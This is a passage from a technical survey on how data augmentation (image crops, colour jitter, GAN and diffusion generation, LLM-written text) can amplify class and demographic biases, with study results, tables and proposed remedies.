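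Training a small model on these edits and their originals raised the share of cases where it classified both versions correctly from 63.5% to 81.0%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary pairs, newly sampled for each pass through the data, raised that accuracy to 88.4% without reducing the gain on the edits and their originals.

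The editing rules never produced neutral pairs, so they created a new imbalance by cutting the neutral share from a third to a sixth. That may explain part of the lost accuracy. The test of the gain used the same editing procedure and the same kind of giveaway phrases, so it doesn't show how the model would perform on MNLI or with cues nobody had looked for.

Checking the edits matters in other tasks too. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) studies opinions about one aspect of a product or service. Adding edits from a prompted language model raised accuracy on edited test pairs from 62.8% to 68.7%, while adding validated edits raised it to 74.6%. The validated edits also raised accuracy on the ordinary test slightly, from 87.2% to 88.4%.

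The same risk arises when training reward models, which score a language model's answers to train it. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes using a language model to improve or worsen an answer in one respect, such as accuracy, and warns that the edit may also change a false cue. For example, a more accurate answer might also be longer, which would teach the reward model to prefer length. The method therefore also pairs the two answers with an unrelated question and labels them a tie, so that the reward model learns to ignore differences irrelevant to the question.

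## Image transformations that lower accuracy for some classes

Image augmentation usually keeps each example's original label, whereas people who edit text examples give each edited example a new one. A developer crops, flips or recolours a photograph and assumes that its label is still right. These changes don't involve a generative model, but they can lower accuracy for some classes while raising average accuracy.

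The most common transformation is the random resized crop. Each time a photograph is used in training, the software crops a random rectangle from it and resizes the rectangle to fit the network's input. The developer sets a minimum area for the rectangle, usually 8% of the photograph, and the software chooses an area uniformly at random between that minimum and 100%. With an 8% minimum, nearly one crop in five covers less than a quarter of the photograph. Colour jitter, another common transformation, randomly changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

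### Lower accuracy behind a higher average

In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) measured how cropping affects accuracy on each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on random crops and varied the minimum share of each photograph that a crop had to keep, from 100% (no cropping) down to 8%. They repeated each setting 20 times. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown". Each class has only 50 test photographs, so a 22-point fall means 11 more errors.

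Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, studied why augmentation lowers accuracy for some classes. In their experiment, lowering the minimum crop size from 60% to 8% of the image area raised average accuracy from 74.7% to 76.8%, but accuracy on the 50 classes that strong cropping hurt most fell from 59.1% to 53.9%.

This is bias amplification in the second sense, since the comparison is with the same model trained on milder crops. ImageNet's classes are nearly equal in size, so most of the imbalance is new, but cropping also seems to widen an existing imbalance. Kirichenko and colleagues found that 21% of the 104 classes with fewer training photographs than the rest were among the most affected, compared with at most about 10% of all classes. Average accuracy on these 104 classes fell by 0.6 points with stronger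 cropping.

The number of classes that lose accuracy depends on which settings are compared. Balestriero and colleagues tested each class for a significant drop between no cropping and the usual cropping. At 99% confidence, they found a drop in 26 classes (2.6%) for ResNet-50, where chance alone would produce about 10 at most. The figure was 0.7% for a small vision transformer, a newer type of network, and zero for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. However, this test would miss the loss when a class gains from mild cropping and then loses part of that gain as the crops get stronger. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the usual setting with the best one for each class, and found that a small vision transformer lost accuracy on much the same classes as ResNet-50.

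Weight decay, which penalizes large weights without changing the images, can also lower accuracy for some classes. In the same kind of test, it significantly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on 15.3% of classes. Some of the effect of cropping may therefore come from limiting what the model can learn, not from wrong labels.

The effect can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained only a final layer to recognise the 10,000 classes of iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Random crops during ImageNet training lowered accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. A developer who picks the pretrained network with the best average accuracy on ImageNet would not expect this drop.

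### How a crop changes the correct label

Let $f^*(x)$ be the correct label of an image $x$. A transformation $T$ preserves the label if

$$f^*(T(x)) = f^*(x)$$

How much of an image can be cropped away before accuracy falls depends on the class. Balestriero and colleagues tested six pretrained networks on crops of different sizes. On average, accuracy began to fall when less than about 30% of the image remained. For some classes, the networks needed only 8% of the image to maintain accuracy, while for others accuracy began to fall at about 50%. All six networks showed the same differences between classes, so averaging their predictions would not remove those differences. The networks had been trained on random crops, so the results show what such networks can recognise, which may differ from what a person could.

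Balestriero and colleagues also prove that a transformation which changes the correct label biases a model that fits its training data perfectly. Such a model gives every crop $T(x)$ the label of the original image, which is wrong whenever $f^*(T(x))$ differs from $f^*(x)$. The proof establishes errors on the crops but not on whole test photographs, and it doesn't show which class will lose accuracy.

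Kirichenko and colleagues use cars and wheels to explain how cropping can lower accuracy for a class. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so it looks like an ordinary photograph from the class "wheel" but keeps the label "car". The model learns to label such images "car", and accuracy on wheels falls. Cropping a photograph of a wheel usually leaves a recognisable wheel, so a class can lose accuracy even when its own labels remain correct after cropping.

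Colour changes can also make some classes harder to tell apart. A car is still a car after its hue changes, but some classes differ mainly in colour. Kirichenko and colleagues found that colour jitter often increased confusion between classes that differ in colour or texture, with an average gain of only 0.1 points. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) describes the same risk for models that control robots. Developers vary the colours in training images to help the robot cope with different lighting, but changing the hue also changes the apparent colour of objects, which matters when the robot is told to pick up the red one. The paper's remedy is to vary brightness, contrast, saturation and sharpness, but not hue.

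### Losses that come from ambiguous labels

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, even if the photograph shows several objects or two class names fit equally well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore rescored their models with newer labels, which vision models had proposed and people had checked. A photograph can have several of these labels, and any of them counts as correct.

Much of the loss disappeared under the new labels. The 50 classes with the largest drops lost 1 point on average, compared with 5 points under the original labels. Accuracy for barn spiders fell from 63% to 47% under the original labels, but under the new labels it was highest with the strongest cropping. The barn spider result, the most striking example in the earlier study, therefore seems to be mostly a labelling problem.

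The drop from 5 points to 1 probably exaggerates how much of the harm was illusory, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose those 50 classes for their losses under the original labels. Other classes lost more under the new labels. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points is a fairer comparison. It fell from 83 to 37, so a little under half as many classes had large losses under the new labels, and none lost more than 11 points.

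The table shows four of the confusions that grew with stronger cropping. Overlap is the share of photographs with either label that have both. The last two columns are in percentage points, measured against the crop setting where the first mistake was rarest and the reverse mistake was most common.

| Correct class | Mistaken for | Overlap | Increase in this mistake | Decrease in the reverse mistake |
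|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglass | Sunglasses | 81% | 13.0 | 22.4 |
| Academic gown | Mortarboard | 50% | 18.4 | 7.0 |
| Mailbag | Purse | 6% | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Bath towel | Pillow | 0% | 4.4 | 0.6 |

"Sunglass" and "sunglasses" are practically the same class, and cropping only changed which name the model predicted more often. Such ambiguous pairs made up about 16% of the confusions in the most affected classes. Another 21% involved objects that often appear together, like gowns and mortarboards. For these pairs, the new labels can hide a real error. Either answer is correct for a photograph that shows both objects, but a model may also answer "academic gown" for a photograph that shows only a mortarboard.

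The largest group, at 53%, consisted of similar but distinct objects, such as frying pans and woks. The remaining 10% were unrelated objects that look alike. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded animals from this count because ImageNet's animal labels are especially unreliable, so the proportions don't cover barn spiders.

### Adjusting the crops for particular classes

Balestriero and colleagues tried to solve this problem by not cropping the classes that lose accuracy, but accuracy on those classes still fell as they cropped the others more strongly. They concluded that cropping most of the data was enough to bias the model against the uncropped classes.

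The example of cars and wheels suggests another explanation, which is that they changed the wrong classes. To help wheels, a developer has to crop cars less. Kirichenko and colleagues did this in three steps:

1. Find the classes whose false positives increased most with strong cropping. A false positive for "car" is a photograph of something else that the model calls a car.
2. For each of these classes, choose the crop floor that gives the fewest mistakes in total, counting both false positives and photographs of the class that the model misses.
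3. Train a new model with those floors, and keep the usual 8% for every other class.

The table gives accuracy in percent under the original labels.

| Crops in training | All classes | 50 most affected classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% floor for every class | 76.8 | 53.9 | 78.0 |
| 60% floor for every class | 74.7 | 59.1 | 75.5 |
| No random crops for classes that lose accuracy | 76.1 | 43.0 | 77.9 |
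| Adjusted floor for 50 classes with more false positives | 76.7 | 56.3 | 77.8 |

The adjusted floors recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points of accuracy that the affected classes had lost, and average accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Removing crops from the affected classes themselves lowered their accuracy by another 11 points, probably because the model no longer saw close-ups labelled "wheel" but still saw close-ups of wheels labelled "car".

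The repair also worked under the new labels, where adjusting 30 classes raised accuracy on the most affected classes from 70.7% to 72.3%. For a small vision transformer, adjusting only ten classes raised that accuracy from 52.3% to 55.5% under the original labels. These gains may be slightly too high because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the floors using the same photographs they used to measure accuracy.

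In machine translation, further training on source-original pairs undid the damage from back-translation, but fine-tuning did not help the affected ImageNet classes. Five more passes through the data with adjusted crops slightly lowered their accuracy, to 53.4%. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the model had already memorised the training photographs. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) instead treats training as a two-player game, and reports that this reduces the extra spread in class accuracies that augmentation causes.

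### Spider webs and polka dots

Cropping can also make a model rely more on false cues. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) compared image classifiers trained with and without standard augmentation (random crops and horizontal flips) to recognise the 17 classes of Living17, a dataset built from ImageNet. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89%.

To find out what else had changed, Shah and colleagues estimated how much each training image influenced the prediction for each test image, by training many models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear model to the results. They looked for groups of test images for which models trained with augmentation relied on different training images than models trained without it. One group showed spiders on webs, and another showed salamanders with yellow spots.

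This suggested that the augmented models were using webs and spots as cues, so Shah and colleagues tested this by laying a faint web pattern over test images of all kinds. The pattern raised the augmented models' average confidence that the image showed a spider by 11 points, and the unaugmented models' by 1. (Elsewhere the paper gives the 11-point figure as 13 or 15.) Yellow polka dots raised the augmented models' confidence in "salamander" by 14 points and the unaugmented models' by 2.

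Random crops could explain the webs. A crop from a photograph of a spider may contain only the web but keeps the label "spider", so the model learns to predict "spider" from a web alone. The polka dots are less clearly a false cue, since real salamanders can have them, but a model that relies on them may ignore the animal's shape.

These tests measure models' confidence on altered images rather than their errors on ordinary ones, and the augmented models made far fewer errors overall. Shah and colleagues were also looking for differences between the two kinds of model. Their results show that augmentation made models rely more on two particular cues, but they don't show that it increases reliance on false cues in general.

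### Cropping in newer vision models

Random cropping is still standard practice, and longer training favors stronger crops. In *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, Chou (2026) trained 522 small vision transformers on ImageNet. With 30 passes through the data, average accuracy was 69.7% when crops had to cover at least 25% of the image and 67.1% when the minimum was 2.5%. With 300 passes, the 2.5% minimum did better, at 79.8% compared with 78.9%. A developer who trains for longer and tunes for average accuracy will therefore tend to choose stronger crops, which may hurt some classes more, although Chou did not report accuracy by class.

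Two developers who report the same minimum crop size may have trained on quite differently cropped images. Chou found that the standard TensorFlow software draws small crops more often than its PyTorch counterpart. When the minimum is 5% of the image's area, roughly 36% of TensorFlow's crops cover less than a quarter of the image, compared with 21% of PyTorch's, ignoring the limits that the image's shape imposes.

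Crops that remove the labelled object can still be useful. *The Efficacy of Semantics-Preserving Transformations in Self-Supervised Learning for Medical Ultrasound* (2025) shows a scan where one crop includes the fluid around a lung and another largely cuts it out. Even so, cropping was the most useful standard transformation for detecting that fluid. The models first trained on the scans without labels, so a crop that missed the fluid did not teach them a wrong diagnosis at that stage.

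Augmentation can also help the groups on which a model does worst. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares accuracy on the worst-off group with and without RandAugment, which applies random colour changes, shifts and distortions. RandAugment raised that accuracy in six of seven comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Mixup, which blends two images and their labels, raised it in four and lowered it in three. But a benchmark of groups can miss losses in individual classes. When Kirichenko and colleagues used RandAugment at its usual strength on ImageNet, average accuracy rose by about 0.5 points, but accuracy on a minority of classes fell by about 4 points.

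## Generated examples for under-represented groups

Unlike cropping and recolouring, which alter existing photographs, a generative model can produce new ones. This is appealing when a dataset has few women or few patients over 80. But the model learns from data with the same imbalance, so it may copy or exaggerate it.

### Generated faces and skin lesions

In *Imperfect ImaGANation*, Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020) trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) on 17,245 photographs of engineering professors at US universities. In a GAN, one network, the generator, makes images, and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to make images that the other network classifies as real. Rare kinds of image seldom affect this training, so the generator may stop producing them, a failure called mode collapse.

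Crowd workers then judged 50 real photographs and 150 images from each GAN. They rated 20% of the real faces as having mostly feminine features and 24% as non-white. With DCGAN, a simple and popular design, those shares fell to 6.7% and 1.3%. ProGAN, a newer design meant to avoid mode collapse, reduced the non-white share to 11.3% but did not significantly reduce the share with mostly feminine features. This is bias amplification in the first sense, since the output was more imbalanced than the training data.

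The DCGAN result is clear even in this small sample. The ProGAN result is weaker, because 24% of 50 photographs is only 12 faces. Recomputing the significance test from these counts gives a p-value of about 0.014, not the published 0.001. Jain and colleagues did not train a classifier on the generated faces, so they could not measure the effect on a later model.

Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros (2022), in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*, did take that step. Photographs of skin lesions often contain hair, rulers, pen marks or a dark frame around the edge. Frames appear over four times as often with malignant lesions as with benign ones, which makes them a false cue for cancer. The researchers trained one GAN on both classes, with the class as an input, and a separate GAN for each class. They labelled the artefacts in 1,000 images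 per class from each source. Each cell gives the number of benign images, followed by the number of malignant images.

| Artefact | Real images | One GAN for both classes | Separate GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 57, 251 | 84, 365 | 78, 381 |
| Ruler | 211, 287 | 186, 110 | 94, 41 |
| Normal hair | 467, 444 | 319, 223 | 190, 234 |
| Short hair | 45, 51 | 8, 8 | 4, 16 |
| Other, such as pen marks or gel | 201, 402 | 106, 128 | 257, 197 |
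| None | 269, 141 | 352, 328 | 412, 289 |

Frames became more common in both classes, so the ratio between the classes hardly changed, but the difference grew from 19 percentage points to 28 and 30. The frames also changed in appearance. They were almost invisible on benign lesions, and large black frames appeared only on malignant ones.

Mikołajczyk and colleagues conclude that GANs strengthen strong biases and weaken minor ones. The results for frames and short hair fit this conclusion, but the link between rulers and cancer reversed. Images with rulers were more often malignant in the real data but more often benign in the generated data. Pen marks appeared only on generated benign lesions.

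The researchers trained a classifier on about 30,000 real images, with or without 15,000 generated malignant ones. They then pasted artefacts onto 7,530 test images and counted how many predictions changed.

| Artefact pasted on | Real images only | With images from one GAN | With images from a separate GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 129 | 223 | 59 |
| Ruler | 81 | 79 | 81 |
| Dense hair | 109 | 439 | 122 |
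| Medium hair | 27 | 74 | 28 |
| Short hair | 77 | 180 | 54 |

Images from the separate GAN halved the classifier's sensitivity to frames, even though frames were at least as closely tied to cancer in those images as in the images that had increased it. Counting artefacts in generated images is therefore a poor way to predict what a classifier will learn from them. The improvement is uncertain because Mikołajczyk and colleagues tried several ways of mixing real and generated images, and only the one they reported did no worse than real data. The results also varied greatly among the five frames they pasted on.

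### Adding the artefact at random

A developer who already suspects frames can deal with them without a generative model. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, pasted the suspect artefact onto training images at random, whatever their class. Suppose a share $a$ of a class already has the artefact, and the developer adds one to each image with probability $p$. The new share is

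$$a' = a + (1-a)\,p$$

and the difference between two classes shrinks by a factor of $1-p$. In their skin-lesion data, 26% of malignant and 5% of benign images had frames. With $p = 0.5$, the shares become about 63% and 53%, so a frame says much less about the diagnosis.

The table shows how many predictions changed when the researchers pasted an artefact onto the test images. It also shows the F1 score on the ordinary test images. The frames used for testing differed from those used in training.

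| Network and artefact | Predictions changed, ordinary training | Predictions changed, $p = 0.5$ | F1, ordinary training | F1, $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, frame | 25.6% | 0.7% | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| EfficientNet, frame | 6.7% | 4.1% | 86.6 | 79.1 |
| Vision transformer, frame | 66.6% | 2.1% | 88.9 | 90.2 |
| DenseNet, ruler | 1.9% | 1.2% | 89.6 | 88.9 |
| EfficientNet, ruler | 2.3% | 2.1% | 87.9 | 89.0 |
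| Vision transformer, ruler | 2.5% | 0.5% | 88.9 | 80.3 |

Sensitivity to the artefact fell in every case, sometimes sharply. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but F1 fell by 7 to 9 points in two of the six cases. The method also worked on photographs of faces, where 11% of the men and 1% of the women wore glasses. Adding glasses to half the training photographs cut the share of predictions that changed from 7.8% to 2.4% for DenseNet and from 2.3% to 1.4% for the vision transformer.

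Random insertion works only for cues that somebody has noticed and can imitate. It also can't supply patients or faces that the dataset lacks.

### Generating equal numbers from each group

In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) generated images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image in small steps. They specified the diagnosis for each image and, in some experiments, the patient's group or the hospital. In those experiments, they generated equal numbers of images from each group but kept each diagnosis as common as in the real data.

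In one experiment on skin conditions, the training set had at most 100 images from the less represented sex. Adding images generated to match a given diagnosis and sex raised the share of high-risk skin cancers the classifier detected by 27%, relative to a classifier trained without them. On an Australian dataset, the increase was 64%, and the difference between the sexes shrank by a factor of 7.5. Combining standard image transformations also improved detection but widened the difference between the sexes. Repeating the smaller group's existing images narrowed the difference slightly.

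The gains on new populations are notable because fairness often fails to carry over to new data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that removing a model's reliance on demographic cues narrowed fairness gaps on familiar data, but the improvement did not transfer to data from other sources.

Similar methods have helped with other kinds of medical data. *Conditional generation of medical time series for extrapolation to underrepresented populations* describes HealthGen, a model that generates intensive-care records for chosen groups of patients. In some settings, its synthetic records made classifiers for clinical predictions fairer.

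In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested whether balancing the groups matters. They adapted Stable Diffusion, a general image generator, to produce chest scans for a given sex and age, with or without signs of COVID-19. One generated set had equal numbers of scans for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis, and another matched the unbalanced proportions of the real data. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for guessing, across ten groups defined by sex and age.

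| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real images | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Real images, balanced by diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 500 real and 40,000 balanced generated images, mixed | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| 40,000 real and 40,000 balanced generated images, mixed | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 40,000 balanced generated images, then 585 real images | 0.81 | 0.52 |

Training on generated images first and real ones afterwards worked much better for the worst-performing group than mixing them. Ibrahim and colleagues say this is because 500 real images can't correct the generator's errors when generated images outnumber them 80 to 1. They also say mixing in generated images harmed the classifier when there were few real images. But they compared that classifier with ones trained on far more real images, not with one trained on the same 500 alone.

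When the first stage used the generated set that kept the real data's group proportions, the average score was about 0.12 lower, however much real data the second stage used. It also stayed below the score for real images alone. This is direct evidence that generated data can copy an imbalance and that balancing the groups can prevent it.

The size of the gains is less certain because, judging by the paper's description of its data, the generator had trained on at least some of the real images later used to test the classifiers. That could raise the score of any classifier trained on the generator's images. The comparison between balanced and unbalanced generated sets is more reliable, because both sets came from the same generator.

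### Biographies written by language models

Language models can write training examples for any group, but their stereotypes may enter the text. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, call the result "bias inheritance". They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write biographies of people in six professions. They then trained the same model on a mixture of these and real biographies, half of them about women. Generated biographies made up 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the mixture.

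In a second set of experiments, the model answered opinion-survey questions as a person from an Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese or Spanish culture. The first three rows below come from the biographies and the others from the survey answers.

| Task | Effect of adding generated text |
|---|---|
| Naming a person's profession | More accurate for men and less accurate for women, at every share |
| Recommending a salary | Higher for both sexes, usually with a larger rise for men |
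| Choosing whom to hire | More candidates with Spanish names, especially men, and fewer with Arabic names |
| Detecting hate speech, spam, and offensive or vulgar language | Generally better at shares of 10% and 20% |
| Detecting misogyny, insults and social bias | Worse even at small shares, and worse still at larger ones |
| Writing stories about named characters | Fewer negative adjectives for Spanish names, but more for Arabic names at 20% and 50% |

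When the prompt specified only a profession, such as professor, Llama wrote biographies of women more often than of men in five of the six professions. A shortage of women in the generated text therefore can't explain the lower accuracy on women's biographies. The content of the biographies must matter as well as their number.

The direction of the bias also depends on the model. When half the data was generated, GPT-4o-mini recommended higher salaries for women and lower ones for men, and chose women more often. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model also shifted towards women. Four Qwen3 models shifted towards men, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the results don't show which way a newer one would shift.

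Most of Li et al.'s prompts deliberately invited bias, for example by asking for a biography of the more outstanding of two colleagues. The results therefore show what can happen but don't indicate what a careful developer should expect.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) used plainer prompts in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained a small Qwen model on 27,752 real biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies, either by continuing the opening of a real one or by following three real examples. The researchers compared how often the model recognised each profession in men's and in women's biographies, then averaged the squared differences across professions.

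After one round of training on generated biographies, this measure rose from 13.2 to between 15.8 and 17.5, depending on the method. Overall accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of its initial 80.1%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the change. Proskurina and colleagues also cite steady or improved perplexity, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and generated text is often easier to predict. Generated text may not explain the whole rise, because training on the real biographies had already raised the measure from 10.3 to 13.2.

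### Warnings, masks and a matching penalty

Li and colleagues tried three ways to limit the inherited bias:

- They put a sentence before each generated text warning that it might contain bias, much like the tag on back-translated sentences.
- They masked names and cultural labels, and replaced words like "he" and "she" with neutral ones.
- They added a penalty during training for differences between generated and real text.

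The penalty compares the average of the model's internal representations, $\phi$, for the two kinds of text:

$$L = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\phi]\big)^2$$

All three remedies improved accuracy on women's biographies. The warning worked best overall, but it could backfire when the generated text explicitly compared a man and a woman and made up 5% of the data. For salaries and hiring, the penalty worked best, though it didn't always undo the harm when generated text made up 50% of the data. Masking was the weakest remedy for gender bias, probably because stereotypes remain in the rest of the text. For the survey answers, masking helped mainly when the generated share was 5%, and no remedy worked well when the prompt simply named a culture.

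Another option is to use style transfer instead of prompting a language model to write as a member of the group. *Style Transfer as Bias Mitigation* (2026) proposes a style-transfer model for producing Arabic mental-health text. It cites earlier evidence of gender bias when researchers prompted GPT-3 to write in male and female voices.

### Conditioning, coverage and checks

Specifying the group lets a developer decide how many examples of it to generate. Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison suggests that this can matter a great deal, but specifying the group isn't always necessary. Ktena and colleagues specified only the diagnosis when generating chest X-rays, yet a classifier trained entirely on the generated images had a 45% smaller gap between the sexes on a dataset from another source. Women were already 41% of the patients in the original data, so the generator had plenty of examples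 to learn from.

Specifying the group isn't always enough either, because it doesn't control what the examples look like. Llama's biographies did harm even when the prompt named the person's gender. Jain and colleagues found something similar with CycleGAN, which alters existing photographs. When they used it to make celebrities look like engineering professors, it lightened the skin of non-white people and gave women more masculine features, even though it started from photographs of people in those groups.

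The successful generators had trained on more real data than the classifiers they helped. In the skin experiments, Ktena and colleagues' generator also learned from unlabelled images, including some from Australia and Colombia, whereas the classifier trained only on labelled American ones. Ibrahim and colleagues' generator trained on 62,829 real images, all with a known diagnosis, sex and age, before the final stage of their method, which used 585 others. They say the method needs a hundredth of the usual real data, but they count only those 585. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the extra real data, which influenced the classifiers through the generated images. A hospital with only a few hundred images could not expect the same result unless someone else had already trained a suitable generator.

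A model can generate too few examples of a group even when it has trained on thousands. If a fifth of the professors' photographs showed feminine features, as in the sample, DCGAN trained on about 3,400 of them and still produced few such faces. The newer diffusion models probably succeed partly because they cover rare cases better, but none of these studies compared them with GANs on the same unbalanced data.

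Researchers in the successful studies often checked the generated examples, but these checks don't explain the success. Three dermatologists examined generated skin images for Ktena and colleagues and found only half of them good enough for a diagnosis. When they could make a diagnosis, their first choice matched the intended condition 56% of the time, about the same as for real images. The researchers used this check to assess the generator, not to remove bad images, and the dermatologists did not judge whether the images showed the intended group.

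Ibrahim and colleagues used a separate classifier to check whether the generated scans showed the intended sex and age group. It recognised the intended sex in about 85% of the scans but the intended age group in only 33% to 37%, compared with 20% expected from guessing among the five groups. Either the scans often showed the wrong age or the classifier was poor at judging it. The supposedly balanced set may therefore have been much less balanced by age than by sex.

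## When augmentation makes a bias worse

The table compares one study from each harmful case, along with the chest-scan study, where generated images improved the scores of the worst-performing group.

| Study | What was lacking | What the researchers added | What suffered | How they noticed | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie and colleagues, back-translation | Parallel data | Natural targets with machine-translated sources | Natural input | Separate scores for natural and translated input | Tags |
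| Kunz, Swedish models | Swedish instructions | Instructions translated from English | Idiomatic phrasing | Pairs of idiomatic and literal sentences | No remedy tested |
| Joshi and He, edited sentence pairs | Examples that break false cues | Minimal edits by crowd workers | Negated sentences that aren't contradictions | Tests for a single cue | More types of edit, for overall accuracy |
| Kirichenko and colleagues, photographs | Variety | Crops covering as little as 8% of the image | A minority of classes | Accuracy by class | Milder crops for the classes that attracted mistakes |
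| Mikołajczyk and colleagues, skin lesions | Malignant examples | Images from one GAN | Images with frames or hair | Artefacts pasted onto test images | A separate GAN for malignant images |
| Li and colleagues, biographies | More training text | Biographies written by a language model | Women's biographies | Accuracy by gender | A warning before each generated text |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, chest scans | Scans from some groups | Equal numbers of generated scans per group | Nothing, when real scans came last | Scores for ten groups | Training on generated scans first |

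In most of these cases, an average score would have hidden the harm. Researchers found it by splitting the results by group or by building a test for one cue. Several remedies kept the added examples and changed how the model learned from them.

### A group's share of the training data

Suppose a group makes up a share $g$ of the real data and $s$ of the synthetic data, and synthetic data make up a fraction $m$ of the combined set. The group's new share is

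$$\text{share} = (1-m)\,g + m\,s$$

If a developer has 10,000 real examples, 10% of them from a minority, and adds 50,000 generated ones, 5% of them from that minority, then $m$ is 5/6 and the minority's share falls to 5.8%. But the number of minority examples rises from 1,000 to 3,500. Performance on the minority can therefore improve even when its share falls, as it did for natural input in the low-resource translation experiments.

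The minority's share rises only if $s$ is larger than $g$. To reach 20% in this example, 22% of the generated examples would have to come from the minority, and this assumes that all of them resemble it. If only half do, just 10.8% of the combined data resembles the minority, barely more than in the real data.

The formula doesn't account for examples that are unnatural or wrongly labelled for one group, such as Llama's biographies of women or crops labelled "car" that show only a wheel.

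*Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) argues that adding generated minority examples has limited value even if the generator draws from the minority class's true distribution. Where the classes overlap, some minority examples look more like the majority. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them do, the paper counts at least $\varepsilon/2$ of the generated examples as invalid, however much data the generator was trained on. Where the classes don't overlap, the new examples are valid but redundant. The paper concludes that oversampling a class amounts to giving it more weight in training, plus an error that the developer can't remove.

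By that definition, newly collected real examples would be just as "invalid", because they come from the same distribution. The argument is therefore more about rebalancing than about generators. It is still a reason to try an easy comparison first, giving the real minority examples more weight before generating any new ones.

In practice, generators also distort the data they copy. *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) proposes measuring the distortion on the majority class, where real examples are plentiful, and applying the same correction to the minority class. This works only to the extent that the generator distorts both classes in the same way, which is clearly not the case for a GAN that stops producing rare faces.

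Researchers can't yet predict a model's behaviour from each group's share of the training data alone. For example, according to *Position* (2026), it remains unknown how many women the training images should contain for an image generator to show women in a profession at a chosen rate.

### Conditions that make harm more likely

A generator may reproduce the imbalance in its own training data. Ibrahim and colleagues got lower scores with generated scans that kept the real proportions than with balanced ones. But copying a false cue doesn't always make a classifier rely on it more, as the separate GAN in the skin-lesion study showed.

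Augmentation may also add more of what the data already covers well. Back-translation adds translated source sentences to a set that already has many, and crowd workers' edits soon repeat the same few changes. But this isn't always enough to do harm, as the gains in low-resource translation show.

Harm is more likely when synthetic examples outnumber real ones and nothing marks them as synthetic. In translation, adding more untagged synthetic data usually increased the loss, and tags removed most of it. Ibrahim and colleagues mixed 40,000 generated scans with varying numbers of real ones. The average score exceeded that of a classifier trained on all 58,499 real scans only when the mixture contained at least about 20,000 real scans. English-to-French translation is the exception, with the largest loss even though real pairs outnumbered synthetic ones.

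Augmentation helps a strong starting model less. Back-translation and edited inference pairs both helped most where real data was scarce. For chest scans, however, mixing real and generated scans worked best when real scans were plentiful, perhaps because the real scans could then correct the generator's errors.

A transformation may be valid for some groups but not for others. For example, a crop may leave only a wheel, or a hue change may turn a red object green. However, some of the apparent harm from cropping came from ambiguous labels.

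Finally, a test set may have the same bias as the added data. This can lead a developer to keep a harmful setting, though it doesn't harm the model directly. WMT's mixed test sets had this problem, but it distorted human rankings less than BLEU rankings.

*A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that amplification also depends on how easy the biased feature is to recognise. The researchers inverted some images in standard datasets and controlled how closely inversion was tied to the class. Models amplified the bias mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class. When the class was easier, they weakened the bias early in training. Frames around lesions, webs behind spiders and the word "no" are all easy to recognise, which may help explain why models rely on them. The study used the same crops and flips for every model,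 however, so it doesn't show how augmentation affected the bias.

Bias amplification was lowest in medium-sized models, probably because small models depend on easy features and large ones can use every available feature. The weight decay that gave the best accuracy was lower than the one that gave the least amplification, so tuning for accuracy alone may leave some avoidable bias.

### Affinity and diversity

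Developers often choose image transformations by trial and error. In *Affinity and Diversity* (2020), Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues proposed two measures to explain which ones work. Affinity shows how unfamiliar the transformed images are to a model trained without them. If that model's accuracy is $A(D)$ on ordinary validation images and $A(D')$ on transformed ones, then

$$\text{affinity} = A(D') - A(D)$$

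Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the transformation, so it is higher when the transformed images are harder to fit.

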